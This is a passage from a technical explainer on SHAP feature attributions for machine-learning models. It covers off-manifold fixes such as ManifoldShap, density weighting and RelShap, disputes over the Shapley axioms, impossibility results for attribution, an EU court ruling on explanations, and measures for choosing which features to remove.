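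If two networks' outputs differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their ManifoldShap coalition values also differ by at most δ, however much the networks disagree outside Z. Among value functions of this kind that are protected against changes to the network outside Z, ManifoldShap stays as close as possible to the interventional distribution.

The attributions depend heavily on the choice of Z. Take the model f = x1 again, but suppose that the two binary features agree in 90 per cent of cases. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have a probability of 45 per cent each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have 5 per cent each. For the input (1, 1), the attributions are:

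| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| ManifoldShap, Z includes combinations above 4% | 1/2 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, Z includes combinations above 6% | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With the lower threshold, Z includes all four combinations, so the result matches the interventional one. With the higher threshold, Z includes only the two common combinations, and the unused feature gets half the credit. ManifoldShap guarantees zero for an unused feature if that feature doesn't affect whether an input is in Z, but a feature strongly correlated with the others usually does. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction within Z, which may differ from the average over all the data.

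Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two features that had a correlation of 0.85. The model used only x1 for realistic inputs, and they then changed it for the unrealistic ones by adding five times x2. These are the shares of 500 explanations that ranked x2 above x1:

| Method | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

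Conditional attributions ranked x2 first in more than 30 per cent of cases, even for the original model. This is an error only by the interventional standard, which the researchers treated as the ground truth.

They also built classifiers for two datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of crime rates. For realistic inputs, the classifiers used only race (the percentage of white residents in the crime data). For unrealistic inputs, they used two invented columns correlated with race. Interventional and conditional attributions both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first. However, the test favoured ManifoldShap because the method used the same region Z that the researchers had used to decide where to change the classifier, whereas an auditor would have to estimate the boundary of that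 region.

ManifoldShap needs little extra computing beyond training the classifier, but it wastes the runs it discards. Zhao and colleagues' classifier for unrealistic inputs rejected 54 per cent of interventional splices for the bike rental data and 45 per cent for the income data. A similar classifier would leave ManifoldShap with about half its runs. If nearly all splices are unrealistic, it may have very few left.

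#### Weighting by density

Yeh and colleagues keep every splice but multiply the network's output by the probability density p of the input. With a single baseline b, their value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) · p(x_S, b_R)

They proved that it is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms involving both the model and the data. For example, it must be linear in both f and p, and a feature counts as irrelevant only if neither f nor p depends on it. Another axiom limits the effect of unlikely inputs. Where the density is 0.001, changing the network's output by 10 changes the coalition's value by only 0.01.

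But the result explains f·p, so it mixes what the network predicts with how common the input is. The attributions add up to f(x)·p(x) − f(b)·p(b) instead of f(x) − f(b). For the two features that are always equal, with f = x1 and a baseline of (0, 0), the input (1, 1) has a probability of 1/2. Each feature gets 1/4, for a total of 1/2, although the prediction is 1 higher than the baseline's.

The mixing can even hide the only feature that a model uses. Taufiq and colleagues give the example f = exp(x1²/2), with two independent standard normal features. The density is proportional to exp(−x1²/2)·exp(−x2²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x1, and the method gives x1 an attribution of zero for every input. The method also gives impossible inputs a value of 0, which isn't necessarily neutral, since in a model of house prices it would mean a price of zero.

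Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicted income and was biased by sex. They retrained it so that sex had the opposite effect on its predictions for unrealistic inputs, while more than 99 per cent of its predictions on the test data stayed the same. The average interventional attribution of sex became negative, but the density-weighted one hardly changed. Estimates of the conditional attribution fell by more than half. For one of these estimates, the researchers had altered the surrogate, and its error on held-out data stayed practically the same (0.0277 instead of 0.0278), so a surrogate's average error can't show whether it has been tampered with.

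The method is also faster to set up than a surrogate. For an image network with 50 classes, training a classifier to estimate the density took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds to train a surrogate. Calculating the Shapley values took about 1,800 seconds per image in either case.

In a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the density-weighted ranking reduced f·p fastest, but the ordinary single-baseline ranking reduced the network's output fastest. The single-baseline ranking in this test would therefore be more useful to people who want to know what affects the output.

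#### Enforcing known rules

RelShap, by Lee and colleagues, uses exact rules instead of an estimated region or density. It collects these rules from the database design, the query that produced the table and the data, then fills in absent features only with values that satisfy the rules. In the earlier example where age determines life stage, if the coalition contains an age of 35, RelShap sets the life stage to "middle-aged" and takes the other absent features from a background row as usual.

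In Lee and colleagues' artificial loan model, which uses only age unless an input breaks this rule, they compared four methods:

| Method | Coalitions that break the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap ranked age above life stage however strongly the model reacted to impossible inputs. ManifoldShap and the conditional method were less affected than KernelSHAP, but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of applicants. The test suits RelShap because the only relation between the features is an exact rule. Like ManifoldShap, RelShap doesn't guarantee zero attribution for an unused feature. If a rule requires x1 and x2 to be equal, each gets an attribution of 1/4 for the model f = x1, which doesn't use x2.

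RelShap can also save time. Once age is in a coalition, adding life stage changes nothing, so RelShap can reuse the smaller coalition's result. Collecting the rules took under 12 seconds for seven of the nine datasets in the study and about eight minutes for the slowest.

Across these datasets, under most settings, RelShap changed the ranking of features by more than a benchmark for random reordering in over half of the explanations. This shows that the rules affect the result, but not that the new rankings are better, since the correct explanations for these real datasets are unknown.

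RelShap has an optional setting that brings back the problem of too few matching cases. If only one applicant in the table is 35, RelShap can use the age to identify that applicant's record and fill in everything else from it. Age alone then reproduces the full input and gets the value f(x), just as x1 = 5 did in the example with 100 rows. Rules that hold only by accident in a small table cause similar errors, and Lee and colleagues advise users to check the rules before applying them.

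RelShap also can't enforce approximate relations, so it is most useful for tables with calculated columns, categories and codes. Few exact rules link the pixels in a photograph, so a surrogate or an estimate of the realistic region is more practical for an image network.

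## What do the Shapley axioms guarantee once a value function is chosen?

People usually justify SHAP by arguing that, for a given value function v, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a set of reasonable axioms. Single-baseline, interventional and conditional attributions use different value functions, so each is the unique solution for its own v, even though they can give different numbers for the same prediction.

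Sundararajan and Najmi made this point in 2020. In their preprint, they wrote that the variety of methods made the uniqueness result "meaningless". They changed the word to "inapplicable" in the published version, which is fairer because the theorem is still true for each value function v.

### Axioms for the game and axioms for the model

A guarantee about v is useful to someone studying a network only if it also holds for the model f. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v, but most users want zero for a feature that never changes the network's output. Conditional Shapley values can give such a feature a nonzero attribution, as the example of two identical features showed.

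The other axioms also have versions for f, and the value function determines which of them hold:

| Property | Single baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused feature gets zero | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| The attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the same features are listed |
| If the output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of that feature never gets a lower attribution | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
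| If the output rises more steeply with a feature, its attribution never shrinks in size | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
| Two features with equal values that the model treats alike get equal attributions | If their baseline values are equal | If the background treats them alike | If the data treat them alike |

Efficiency holds for all three, each with its own reference prediction.

### How conditional values break the axioms for f

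Sundararajan and Najmi showed the failures of dummy and linearity with one small dataset. Nearly all of its rows are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers. The explained input, (5, 5), is extremely rare. One model is x2², which ignores x1, and another is x1, which ignores x2. These are the conditional values, ignoring the tiny effect of the rare row on the averages:

| Coalition | Model x2² | Model x1 | Model x1 + x2² |
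|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| {1} | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| {2} | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| {1, 2} | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| **Attribution of each feature** | 11.25 | 2 | 13.25 |

Either feature alone identifies the row, so whichever enters first gets all the credit. In the model x2², the unused feature x1 therefore gets 11.25, half of the total.

In their linearity example, Sundararajan and Najmi treated the models x1 and x2² as functions of one feature each. The feature x2 therefore gets the full 22.5 for the model x2² and nothing for the model x1, where it isn't listed. These attributions add up to 22.5, but x2 gets only 13.25 for the combined model.

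This failure comes from changing the list of features between calculations. With both features listed every time, x2 gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. Attributions always add up this way when the list is fixed, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages. Yeh and colleagues point out that if v is linear in the model, the Shapley values are too.

Sundararajan and Najmi also reported large failures of linearity for an ensemble of two small decision trees. A tree of depth two uses at most three features, so the failures probably arose because the two trees were explained over different feature lists. Including every feature in each explanation avoids this problem when the members of an ensemble are explained separately and the results are averaged.

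Conditional values can also make an increasing model look decreasing. One example is the model 100·x1 + x2 with three equally likely rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). x2 gets about +16.1 for the input (1, 0) but about −7.9 for the input (1, 1), where x2 is higher. The output rises with x2, but half of the rows with x2 = 1 have x1 = 0 and therefore a very low output, so learning that x2 is 1 lowers the expected output.

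The fourth row of the table applies to interventional attributions too. Suppose x1 is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, independently of x2, and the explained input has x1 = 2. In the model √x1 + x2, x1 gets 0.03, because √2 is slightly above the average square root. The model x1 + x2 rises more steeply with x1 everywhere, but x1 gets exactly zero, because 2 is the average. Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" still holds, since it concerns marginal contributions to v, but it doesn't guarantee that a feature with a stronger effect gets a larger attribution.

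#### The diabetes model

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a Lasso model on data from 442 diabetes patients to see whether unused features get credit in practice. The model predicted disease progression over a year from ten features: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements. It gave non-zero weights only to body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, so the other seven features had no effect on any prediction.

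They explained 20 predictions. The conditional attributions of the seven unused features were not zero, while the single-baseline attributions were.

The unused features got credit partly because of how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional values. They averaged the model's outputs over training rows that matched the explained input, either exactly or within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. They noted that with a tiny amount of noise in the data, exact matching would give all ten features equal attributions. The credit may therefore reflect both real correlations and a lack of matching rows.

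### A uniqueness result for single baselines

Sundararajan and Najmi proved a uniqueness theorem about f for single baselines. When features can take any value, infinitely many methods satisfy the four standard axioms, so those axioms alone do not guarantee uniqueness. For example, integrated gradients satisfies the same four axioms as single-baseline Shapley values, but it moves all the features together in a straight line from their baseline values to their explained values, whereas single-baseline Shapley values switch each feature in one step.

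*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) considers methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy, and that never give a negative attribution when the output can't fall on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth models, every such method is an average over paths from the baseline to the input along which no feature moves backwards. These conditions leave the choice of paths open. Shapley values average over the n! paths that change one feature at a time.

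To single out Shapley values, Sundararajan and Najmi added two axioms to efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry:

- **Affine scale invariance:** changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its attribution.
- **Demand monotonicity:** if the output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of that feature never gets a lower attribution.

The second axiom rules out integrated gradients. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of x1 and x2, the baseline is (0, 0), and x2 = 1. When x1 is 0.9, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 0.9 to x1. If x1 rises to 5, the output rises to 1, but the attribution of x1 falls to zero because x2 is now the smaller input. The Shapley attribution of x1 rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

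If we replace demand monotonicity with the proportionality axiom, the unique method becomes integrated gradients instead of Shapley values. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For the model (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

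#### The conditions of the proof

The proof relies on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a service among its users. In that setting, nobody's demand is negative and extra demand never lowers the cost. The proof turns a model into two problems of this kind:

1. Shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, and reverse its sign if its explained value is then negative. Affine scale invariance guarantees that this doesn't change the attributions.
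2. Add to the model a linear function steep enough that the total never falls as any feature rises. The model is then the difference between this total and the linear function, and both are valid cost functions.
3. Apply the economic theorem to each of them and subtract the results, which linearity allows.

The second step requires a limit on how steeply the model can fall, since otherwise no linear function would be steep enough.

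*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) criticised an earlier uniqueness proof for integrated gradients because it applied results about cost-sharing directly to networks. Those results assume cost functions that are smooth and never decrease, but a network's output can fall as an input rises and can have kinks, for example where a ReLU switches on. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that the same criticism applies to Sundararajan and Najmi's proof for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi's proof for Shapley values uses the same three steps, and the second step handles falling outputs but not kinks. No one disputes that single-baseline Shapley values satisfy the axioms, but it remains open whether the proof rules out every other method for networks with kinks.

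The theorem applies to each baseline separately, so even a perfect proof would not settle which baseline to use. Interventional attributions are averages of single-baseline attributions, so they also satisfy the dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi also showed that conditional attributions can match single-baseline ones as closely as one likes if they are calculated on an artificial dataset. The features in this dataset are independent, and each nearly always takes its baseline value and very rarely its value in the input being explained. Conditional attributions therefore violate the dummy axiom only when the features are dependent.

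### What symmetry requires

Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their axioms because they thought it followed from the others. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, a rule that always adds the features in the order x1, x2, x3 instead of averaging over all orders. This rule satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three axioms, but for the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, it gives x3 the whole output of 1, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected theorem that includes a form of symmetry.

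DeepSHAP can break symmetry because it works through a network step by step. Suppose a network calculates the product of x1, x2 and x3 by multiplying x1 by x2 first, then multiplying the result by x3. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, DeepSHAP gives half of the credit at the last step to x3 and half to the product of x1 and x2, so the attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, the attributions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though the output is the same for every input.

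Researchers disagree about whether interventional and conditional attributions also violate symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model x1 + x2, where each feature can be 1 or 2. The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional attributions are the same. If x1 is 2 in 90 per cent of cases and x2 is 2 in 10 per cent, their means are 1.9 and 1.1. At the input (2, 2), x1 therefore gets 0.1 and x2 gets 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of symmetry because the model is symmetric in the two features and their values are equal.

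Janzing and colleagues reply that the result makes sense because the attributions explain why this output differs from the average, and the value further from its mean contributes more to the difference. If x1 were at its mean, we would say it contributed nothing. They add that v isn't symmetric in this example, since v({1}) is 3.1 and v({2}) is 3.9, so the symmetry axiom for v doesn't require equal shares.

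Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. For single baselines, Sundararajan and Najmi's own symmetry axiom requires equal attributions only if the two features also have equal baseline values. Applying the same condition to a background distribution removes the conflict, and Sundararajan and Najmi accept elsewhere that symmetry for a random baseline needs a distribution that is symmetric in the features. Still, their example shows that unequal attributions don't prove that a model gives the features unequal weight.

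### The objection to additivity

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, questions the additivity axiom, which requires the attributions for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the attributions for each game. The sum of two games has no obvious meaning. In a 1994 textbook, the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein described the axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and dummy.

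Without additivity, the axioms also allow a rule that gives zero to every feature that adds nothing to any coalition and splits the total equally among the rest. For the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that have means of zero, this rule gives each feature 2, while the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. The equal split is useless here, and Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for explaining additive models, in which each feature has its own separate effect.

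Their objection is that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some other models. If a model multiplies independent features with means of zero, every coalition except the full one has a value of zero, so the features all get the same attribution, whatever their values. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 2, 10), each feature gets 20/3, although x3 is ten times as large as x1.

Equal shares are defensible in this case. The average output is zero, and so is the value of any coalition that lacks one of the three features, so all three are equally necessary. The result also depends on the means. With two features and a baseline of (1, 1), the product at (2, 10) gives x1 an attribution of 5.5 and x2 one of 13.5. Still, Kumar and colleagues are right that equal shares don't show that the features work only in combination. A reader who sees 20/3 three times could easily think that each feature adds 20/3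 on its own.

### Shapley values and additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out what happens to interactions between features. A generalized additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, such as g1(x1) + g2(x2) + g3(x3). The curves can have any shape, but the features don't interact. Any other model can be written as a similar sum by adding terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of features, and this can be done in many ways for the same model.

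Each value function corresponds to one way of splitting the model into main effects and interactions. The calculation is the same as in the functional ANOVA, but with v(S) in place of the background averages. Conversely, each way of splitting the model corresponds to exactly one value function, provided that v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S. Choosing v therefore means choosing what counts as a main effect and what counts as an interaction. The Shapley formula still divides each interaction equally among the features involved, even when those features are dependent.

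Interventional Shapley values reflect the structure of the model. If f is additive, meaning that it is a sum of single-feature functions g_i, the attribution of feature i is g_i(x_i) minus the average of g_i, however strongly the features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by training an additive model on a census dataset and explaining it with KernelSHAP. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. The result also covers neural additive models, which sum the outputs of small networks, one for each feature.

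Conditional values recover the curves only if the features are independent. In the earlier example of f = x1 with two identical features, both main effects are 1/2, so the interaction must be −1/2 for the three terms to add up to the correct total. The model has no interaction, but the conditional value function creates one because the two features carry the same information. The Shapley values split this interaction equally, so each feature gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

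Most neural networks have interactions between features, and an attribution alone doesn't show how much of it comes from them. A feature can get zero because its interactions cancel. For the model x1·x2 − x1·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 0, 1/2 and −1/2, so x1 gets zero although it appears in both terms. The dummy axiom guarantees that an unused feature gets zero, but an attribution of zero doesn't prove that the feature is unused.

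Bordt and von Luxburg propose reporting interactions as separate numbers, up to a size that the user chooses. This becomes difficult for large groups of features. In a test on artificial checkerboard patterns, they could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-feature interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. Ten features also have 1,023 possible terms, too many for most readers.

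### Different games with the same Shapley values

Three simple models show how much information an attribution leaves out. Take two features that can be 0 or 1, an explained input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0):

| Model | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of x1 and x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Average of x1 and x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Larger of x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

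The attributions are identical for all three models, but both features are necessary in the first, each adds half in the second, and either is enough in the third. If the features were reasons for refusing a loan, an applicant could change the output from 1 to 0 by fixing one problem in the first model but would have to fix both in the third.

*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) explains that describing a game with n players takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers once v(∅) is fixed at zero. The Shapley value returns only n numbers, so with ten features it reduces 1,023 numbers to 10. Because the Shapley value is linear, the games it maps to zero form a vector space, called the null space. Its dimension grows quickly with the number of features and is 1,013 for ten. Adding any nonzero game from the null space to v changes the coalition values but leaves every attribution the same.

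Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that a game's Shapley values don't determine which rankings of its players are best. They scored a ranking by adding the players one at a time, from highest ranked to lowest, and summing the coalition's value at each step, so a ranking scores well if it reaches high values early. They proved that with three or more players, one can divide the possible rankings into at least two groups and then alter any game, without changing its Shapley values, so that its best rankings all fall in whichever group one chooses.

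They also constructed two games with four players whose sum behaves badly:

| Game | Shapley values of players 1 to 4 | Shapley ranking | Score of that ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5, −3.67, −0.33, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10, the best possible |
| Second | 5.25, 0.42, −2.42, −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, the best possible |
| Sum of both | 0.25, −3.25, −2.75, −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30, the worst possible |

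Each Shapley value of the combined game is the sum of the values above it, as additivity requires. But the ranking these values produce is the worst of all 24, and the best would score 0.

Li and colleagues found this example by random search, so it doesn't show how often the problem affects trained networks. Their score adds players in a single order, whereas a Shapley value averages over all orders, so the two can fail to match even when the Shapley values satisfy the axioms. The example matters most to people who use SHAP to select features and expect the top few to produce a high output together.

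Li and colleagues instead find the additive game closest to v under a different measure of distance and use its coefficients as attributions. Most methods of this kind keep symmetry and the dummy axiom but give up linearity and efficiency, and they showed promise on the ranking score in the experiments. They still give some different games the same attributions, because no continuous rule can map 1,023 numbers to 10 without doing so. Dropping linearity only changes which games share the same attributions.

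### The case for the axioms

The strongest reply to the objection about additivity is that the Shapley value can be derived without it. In the 1985 proof that Lundberg and Lee drew on, Young replaced additivity and dummy with the requirement that a player's share depends only on that player's marginal contributions. This requirement, efficiency and symmetry together give the same formula. The equal split fails Young's requirement. If the weight of x3 in the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 rises from 3 to 6, the equal split raises the attribution of x1 from 2 to 3, although x1 still adds 1 to every coalition. Any other method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry will also sometimes change a feature's attribution when its marginal contributions stay the same.

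Basteck and Huettner (2023) offer another replacement for additivity, the requirement that no group of players can gain by shifting value among its own subgroups or by lowering its own worth. This is a good reason to use the Shapley value among companies that share costs, but a weaker one in machine learning, because features such as blood pressure and age don't act strategically. Young's requirement is easier to defend for features because it doesn't depend on players having motives.

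Linearity is also directly useful for explaining models. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that any list of attributions forces a model into the form of a sum, so it should at least preserve the sums the model already contains. If a prediction is the average of five networks' predictions, each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions in the five networks. Linearity is also needed to show that interventional attributions are averages over background rows, and the confidence intervals based on that result depend on it too.

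Axioms can also settle some choices without an experiment. Sarpong and Commey point out that an axiom is a proven property of a method, so it holds for every dataset. They also note that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. A developer who needs unused inputs to receive zero attribution can rule out conditional attributions for correlated features. If the developer also wants the explanation to ignore impossible inputs, they must give up efficiency, as the example of two identical features showed.

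## Do SHAP values answer the questions people ask of them?

People usually look at a SHAP chart to help them decide something. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, a developer wants to know which features can be removed from the network, and a researcher wants to know what causes a disease. A SHAP value measures only a feature's average contribution to the gap between one prediction and a reference prediction.

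### Would changing this feature change the output?

Suppose a linear credit model adds 2 points to an applicant's score for every thousand euros of savings. An applicant whose savings are 3,000 euros below average gets an interventional attribution of −6 for savings, and one whose savings are 3,000 euros above average gets +6. Another thousand euros would raise both scores by 2 points. The sign of the attribution depends on whether the applicant's savings are above or below average, so it doesn't show by itself whether saving more would raise the score.

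For a linear model, we can recover a feature's weight by dividing its attribution by its distance from the average. This fails when the model is curved. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, gives the example f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the attribution is +2. Any change to this person's x would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum, yet a positive attribution for an above-average x could be read as a reason to raise x further.

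The attribution can even have the opposite sign to the model's slope. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies a family of models that includes f = x² − x. Suppose x has a mean of 0 and x² has a mean of 0.6. At x = 1 the output is 0 and the average output is 0.6, so the attribution is −0.6. Because x is above its mean, this suggests that raising x lowers the output. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so a small increase in x raises the output. If we replace x² with a·x² and draw a from a standard normal distribution, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for about 30 per cent of the models.

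#### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem (PNAS, 2024) covers every attribution method that is what they call "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if it satisfies efficiency. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its function would get as a one-feature model. Single-baseline Shapley values, interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients all have both properties. The proof doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which Bilodeau and colleagues left to later work.

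The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, and part of the background lies there.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any of the ways the user wants to tell apart near the explained input, and that consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Networks with ReLU units meet this condition if they are large enough, because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

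A model with one feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. The feature's explained value is 5, the background values are 0 and 10 in equal numbers, and the user wants to know about changes of up to 1. Two networks have these outputs, with straight lines in between:

| Feature value | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Network B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

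Both networks output 5 for the explained input and 3 on average over the background, so the attribution is +2 in both cases. Near the explained input, A's output rises as the input increases, while B's falls, so someone who knows the input, the background and the attribution still can't tell whether a higher value would raise the output. If both networks instead output 7 at 0 and at 10, the attribution becomes −2, even though their outputs near the explained input, between 4 and 6, stay the same.

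Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model can combine any behaviour near the explained input with any attribution value. They also considered rules that use the attribution to decide whether a model is rising or falling. For any such rule, the guaranteed success rate on rising models and the guaranteed success rate on falling models add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1, because it is right half the time on each kind of model.

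These are worst-case guarantees, which have to hold for every model in the set. The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks resemble A or B, and training might favour simple functions for which attributions are more informative.

#### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded whether higher or lower values gave the larger average output. They then tried to predict which it was from the feature's attribution, assuming that a high attribution means raising the feature raises the output. In a second task, they used the size of the attribution to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

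SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Some methods that use only the network's behaviour near the input, including its gradient there, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

Part of the result for the first task follows from the rule they used, which ignores whether the feature's value is above or below average. Even for the savings model, this rule would do no better than guessing if as many applicants were above the average as below it. An analyst who considered which side of the average the value was on might do better with networks that are nearly linear. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every rule, including one designed for a particular input and background. The second task doesn't have it either, because it used only the size of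 the attribution.

#### Running the network instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again as a direct test. For a rejected applicant, that means copying the application, trying a range of incomes and looking at the scores.

They calculated how many runs such a test needs to find out whether a network responds to ten pixels where a watermark appears. If the network's output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs give a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting that a 5 per cent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The test never gives a false positive. KernelSHAP needed more than ten times as many runs to explain one prediction of the mortality network. By the same reasoning, about a dozen runs are enough for a single feature, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features that change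 together, so a full search over many features is impractical.

Like splicing, changing one entry can produce an input that could not occur. But here the user chooses the inputs and can leave out the impossible ones.

SHAP includes a comparison of this kind but averages it with many others. The effect of replacing only feature i with background values is the marginal contribution of i to the coalition of all the other features. In the Shapley formula, this contribution has a weight of 1/n, which is 1/79 for the mortality network. The averaging doesn't change the result in a linear model, as in the LendingClub test, because the interventional contribution of i is the same for every coalition.

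European law may require an answer to this kind of question. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

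In February 2025 the Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. For profiling like this, the Court said, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court didn't prescribe a technical method, but rerunning the scoring model with altered data shows at what point a different income or address would have changed the decision, which a list of SHAP values doesn't show.

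### Which features can be dropped?

A developer who wants a smaller network can't rely on low SHAP values to choose which features to remove. Checking whether a feature can be removed safely requires comparing a network trained with it to one trained without it, and SHAP explains only one trained network. Suppose two features are always equal and the network outputs their average. Both get the same interventional attribution, which can be large, but the developer can remove either one and retrain without losing accuracy.

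Shapley values that account for correlation don't solve the problem. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example with three features in a chain. X1 is random, X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus more noise, and the outcome Y is X3 plus more noise. X1 and each noise term have a variance of 1. Once we know X3, the other two features add no information about Y, so we can drop both.

The example uses Shapley values to measure importance over the whole population instead of explaining one prediction. A coalition's value is the amount by which knowing its features reduces the average squared error in predicting Y. The reduction is 1 for X1 alone, 2 for X2 with or without X1, and 3 for any coalition that includes X3.

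| Order | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| **Minimum** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two redundant features get 39 per cent of the total importance because each is useful when X3 isn't yet known. Zheng and Raskutti propose using the minimum instead of the average. In this example, the minimum is above zero only for X3, the only feature worth keeping.

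The minimum gives the right answer only if a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. The product of A and B from an earlier example, where each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, breaks this condition. Neither feature helps on its own, so both have a minimum of zero and the method would discard both, although together they determine the output. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assumption. They also assume that the outcome doesn't affect the features, which rules out diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. In the diabetes example, breakfast adds nothing until the doctor knows the glucose reading, so the minimum would discard a feature that helps the diagnosis.

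#### Leaving a feature out

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) prefer a simpler measure called LOCO ("leave out covariates"). It is the increase in expected squared error when we leave out one feature and refit the model. In the chain, LOCO is 0 for X1 and X2, and 1 for X3.

With prediction error as the value function, a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of its LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) values across the full model and all the smaller models that include the feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why a feature's importance should depend on these smaller models, most of which predict badly. They also find Shapley values hard to interpret, asking "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" A LOCO value of 7.2 means that the squared error rises by 7.2 without the feature. A Shapley value ten times as large as another doesn't mean that the feature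 is ten times as important in any obvious sense.

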